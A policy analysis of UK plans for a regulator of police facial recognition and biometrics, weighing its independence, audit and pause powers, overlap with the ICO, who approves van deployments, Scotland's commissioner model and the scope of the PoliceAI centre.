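The civil liberties organisation Liberty says the body "must be truly independent" of government and law enforcement. This would rule out placing it in the Home Office, and probably filling its senior posts with officers on loan from the police. Former officers could still be useful, since they know how a busy control room works.

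Webster has asked for powers of audit and inspection as well as compliance. He welcomed the commitment to compliance powers but wants more detail before he can judge whether the regulator could carry out audits. A general power to monitor compliance could mean visiting a force and watching its operators, or reading an annual return. The bill should name the records the regulator can demand and make clear that vendors can't use contracts to keep them secret.

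The new body may get some of the expertise it needs from the government's proposed merger of Webster's office with the Forensic Science Regulator, which sets quality standards for forensic work. That regulator once objected that nobody knew the error rates of the Met's "super-recognisers", so its staff already ask the right sort of question. Webster thinks the two offices' existing powers would have to grow, according to Biometric Update's *Set and enforce clear lines for police biometrics, UK Commissioner tells policymakers*. He also wants an independent advisory group involved from the start.

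The biometrics commissioner currently reports to the Home Secretary, who publishes the commissioner's report on DNA and fingerprints but can leave out parts that they think would harm the public interest or national security. Removing a detail is sometimes justified, but if the new regulator inherited this arrangement, a Home Secretary could delay or trim an embarrassing finding about their own department. It would be safer to let the regulator publish directly and require the minister to get a judge's permission to withhold anything.

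### The ICO would remain a separate regulator

In May the King's Speech promised a "single, expert regulatory body", according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. But the ICO would still enforce data protection law, so a police force that keeps custody pictures too long could answer to two regulators.

The ICO supports responsible police use of facial recognition. In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), it argues that data protection law must remain central because of the crucial protections it provides, and that the legislation should be specific enough to reduce the risks. The ICO has an interest in keeping its own powers, but it is right that forces shouldn't be able to replace their existing duties with a new code.

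Overlap can help, because one regulator may catch what the other misses. But each may also assume the other is checking, which is why Webster asks for clear coordination. The two bodies could agree that the ICO handles how police collect, store and delete pictures, while the new regulator tests the software's accuracy and its operators. They would also need a duty to share findings, or the new regulator could discover biased software and not tell the ICO.

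### Ordering a pause and asking for one

By the Home Office's description, the regulator would have to ask a court to pause a deployment, and the court would decide. That is a weaker power than the one reported in Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, which describes a body "with the power to pause deployments".

If a regulator can order a pause, it sends the force a notice, and the force must stop or appeal. If the regulator has to seek an injunction, it must first collect evidence, hire lawyers and persuade a judge. The force can keep using the system in the meantime unless the judge grants a temporary order. At the current rate, if a case about the national database took three months, police would make about 75,000 more searches before the ruling.

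The ICO can already order a force to stop using personal data unlawfully. An appeal normally suspends its order, but the ICO can demand faster compliance in urgent cases. So under the announced plan, the specialist regulator would have a weaker means of stopping police facial recognition than the ICO, a general data regulator.

There are good reasons to involve a judge. A mistaken pause could let a dangerous man walk past a camera that would have identified him, and a regulator might order one too quickly after bad press. A judge is also harder for a minister to pressure, and police who defy an injunction can be in contempt of court. The law could keep these advantages by letting the regulator order a short pause, perhaps 14 days, and requiring a judge's approval to extend it. The force could argue its case within two weeks, but it couldn't keep using the technology in the meantime.

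The grounds for an injunction may matter even more than the procedure. The Home Office would reserve injunctions for extreme cases in which forces fail to comply with regulations. Unless those regulations set a standard for catching errors, a force whose operators missed most wrong matches might not be in breach, in which case the regulator could not seek an injunction.

The regulator would also struggle to prove a breach unless it could insist on large enough tests. Suppose the code required operators to reject 90% of planted false matches, and a force's operators rejected 16 out of 20. Their true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%, so the force's barrister could argue that it had met the standard. If they rejected 160 out of 200, the range would be roughly 74% to 85%, and that argument would fail.

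Big Brother Watch calls the plan "totally inadequate" because codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". That fairly describes the existing camera code, but whether it applies to the new one depends on what the bill says about breaches. The criticism would be much weaker if a breach were enough for an injunction, but the government hasn't said that it would be.

The group also wants police to stop expanding the technology until the safeguards exist. The government is paying for more live facial recognition vans before then, and the January white paper planned to increase their number from 10 to 50. By the time the regulator starts work, forces will be used to having them. But a complete halt would prevent some arrests, and false alerts from the current live systems are rare. The government could instead let forces keep the vans they have and add new ones only after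 tests of both the software and the operators for each van.

### Who should approve a deployment

Webster and the campaign groups disagree more sharply with current practice on who decides to send out a van. At the moment a police superintendent can authorise it, according to a House of Lords question in Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism*. The November announcement doesn't promise to move that decision outside the police. Under the government's fuller response, quoted by Biometric Update, the law will "require justification according to specific criteria". It would also make forces weigh the seriousness of the crime, the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights. Better criteria would make a superintendent's decision easier to challenge afterwards, but the decision would still be made by someone with an interest in its outcome.

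In June 2026, 12 organisations including Liberty, Big Brother Watch and the law reform charity JUSTICE called for a judge or an independent administrative authority to approve each live deployment. Police would have to show that the person they were looking for would be at the location and that they had exhausted other ways of finding that person. Liberty would copy the EU's 24-hour exception for emergencies.

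The strongest practical objection is the workload. If 50 vans each went out twice a week, judges would have to decide roughly 5,200 applications a year, or around 20 every working day. They might approve them with little thought, making outside authorisation another nominal check. But the campaigners' criteria would also reduce the number of applications, because police usually can't show that a particular person will be on a particular high street on Saturday. Many routine deployments would therefore never reach a judge. Supporters of the current approach would count this as a loss, because the cameras find people whose whereabouts the police don't know.

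Webster makes a narrower proposal, in which an independent regulator would authorise high-risk uses in advance. This would keep the number of cases manageable if the law defined "high-risk" tightly. But the regulator would then be auditing its own approvals. Leaving the approvals to judges would avoid that conflict.

Neither proposal would catch a wrong match by itself, but whoever grants approval could ask a police force for its operators' latest test results and refuse if it had none.

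### Scotland's commissioner answers to Parliament

Scotland already has a commissioner whose remit covers police images. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 created the post, and the Scottish Parliament approved the commissioner's code of practice in November 2022.

| | England and Wales now | Scotland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the commissioner | Home Secretary | Scottish Parliament nominates, monarch appoints |
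| Who receives the reports | Home Secretary | Scottish Parliament |
| Police images in the remit | No, apart from the camera code | Yes |
| If police break the code | No power to enforce it | Compliance notice, then the Court of Session |

A commissioner chosen by legislators has less reason to please the justice minister. Webster, by contrast, has stepped back from his university post for what Biometric Update describes as a two-year stint. Two years is a short time to learn the job, carry out an audit and see whether a force has acted on it, and anyone who wanted a second term would have to consider the Home Secretary's opinion.

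The Scottish commissioner, Brian Plastow, can't shut down a system on his own authority either. But he can issue a formal notice that sets out what the police must change, and go to Scotland's highest civil court only if they don't comply. The judge then has a specific instruction to consider and the police's failure to follow it. England and Wales could adopt this process without giving the regulator an unrestricted power to stop police work.

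Scotland hasn't tested these powers in the hardest cases. Its police had not deployed live facial recognition when Plastow welcomed the English plans, so he has never had to tell a chief constable to stop using it. His powers also don't extend to the Home Office, which supplies the search software for the national database. Scotland's better-designed regulator can therefore complain about that software but can't make the Home Office replace it.

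### PoliceAI and the systems left out

The regulator still needs an act of Parliament, but PoliceAI, the organisation that promotes police AI, is already at work. The government set it up as a national centre within the College of Policing, with £115 million over three years. Sampson's *Official Recognition* describes its task as "identifying, testing and then scaling AI technology". The Independent reports that it will also oversee the 50 vans. In July 2026 a member of the House of Lords cited reports that it would run large-scale pilots in up to ten forces.

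PoliceAI could do a lot of good by testing widely used products once on behalf of all forces. Its director, Al Murray, welcomes the new framework because it would help forces adopt the technology consistently and with public confidence. Police also have practical reasons to want clearer rules. Biometric Update reports that Merseyside Police have avoided facial recognition because of concerns about some 300,000 mugshots.

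But PoliceAI can't be the independent auditor, because people will judge it by how many useful tools it spreads. An employee who found that operators miss half of a system's errors would have to tell colleagues who were trying to roll that system out to ten forces. PoliceAI should publish its test results and data so that the regulator can repeat the most important tests.

For many of PoliceAI's tools, there may be no regulator to do this. The planned framework covers "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", and the Home Office also refers to "overt surveillance technologies". The announcement uses a broader phrase, police use of "current and future technologies", and Webster expects Parliament to be able to add more technologies later. Under the narrower wording, the new body probably wouldn't cover the West Midlands models that predict which offenders or stalkers will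 commit serious crimes, or its forecasts of knife crime by area. It also wouldn't cover a chatbot that answers calls to the police. Sampson, the former commissioner, complains that it would oversee "some uses of some biometrics for some law enforcement purposes".

JUSTICE (2026) proposes to define the regulator's scope by what a tool does. Its framework would cover any tool that public bodies use for law enforcement to identify, classify, match, monitor, profile or infer something about individuals or groups. This would include the models that score offenders, and it would apply to local councils, the tax authority and the benefits department as well as the police. A force couldn't then escape supervision by replacing a face search with software that predicts behaviour from arrest records. But the workload would be much larger, and a small regulator with thousands of systems to watch might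 examine none of them properly. It could keep a register of them all and audit only those that can lead to a stop, an arrest or a refusal of protection.

Private users such as shops raise a similar problem, because a shop's wrong match can also bring the police to an innocent person. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said in a written statement that the bill would make the rules for private companies consistent with those for law enforcement where appropriate. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute says it is "vital" that the private code be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*. The institute also wants a single body to oversee both sectors. If the code were voluntary, the shops most careless about wrong matches could ignore it, and the regulator would learn of their errors only if the police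 recorded where their information came from.
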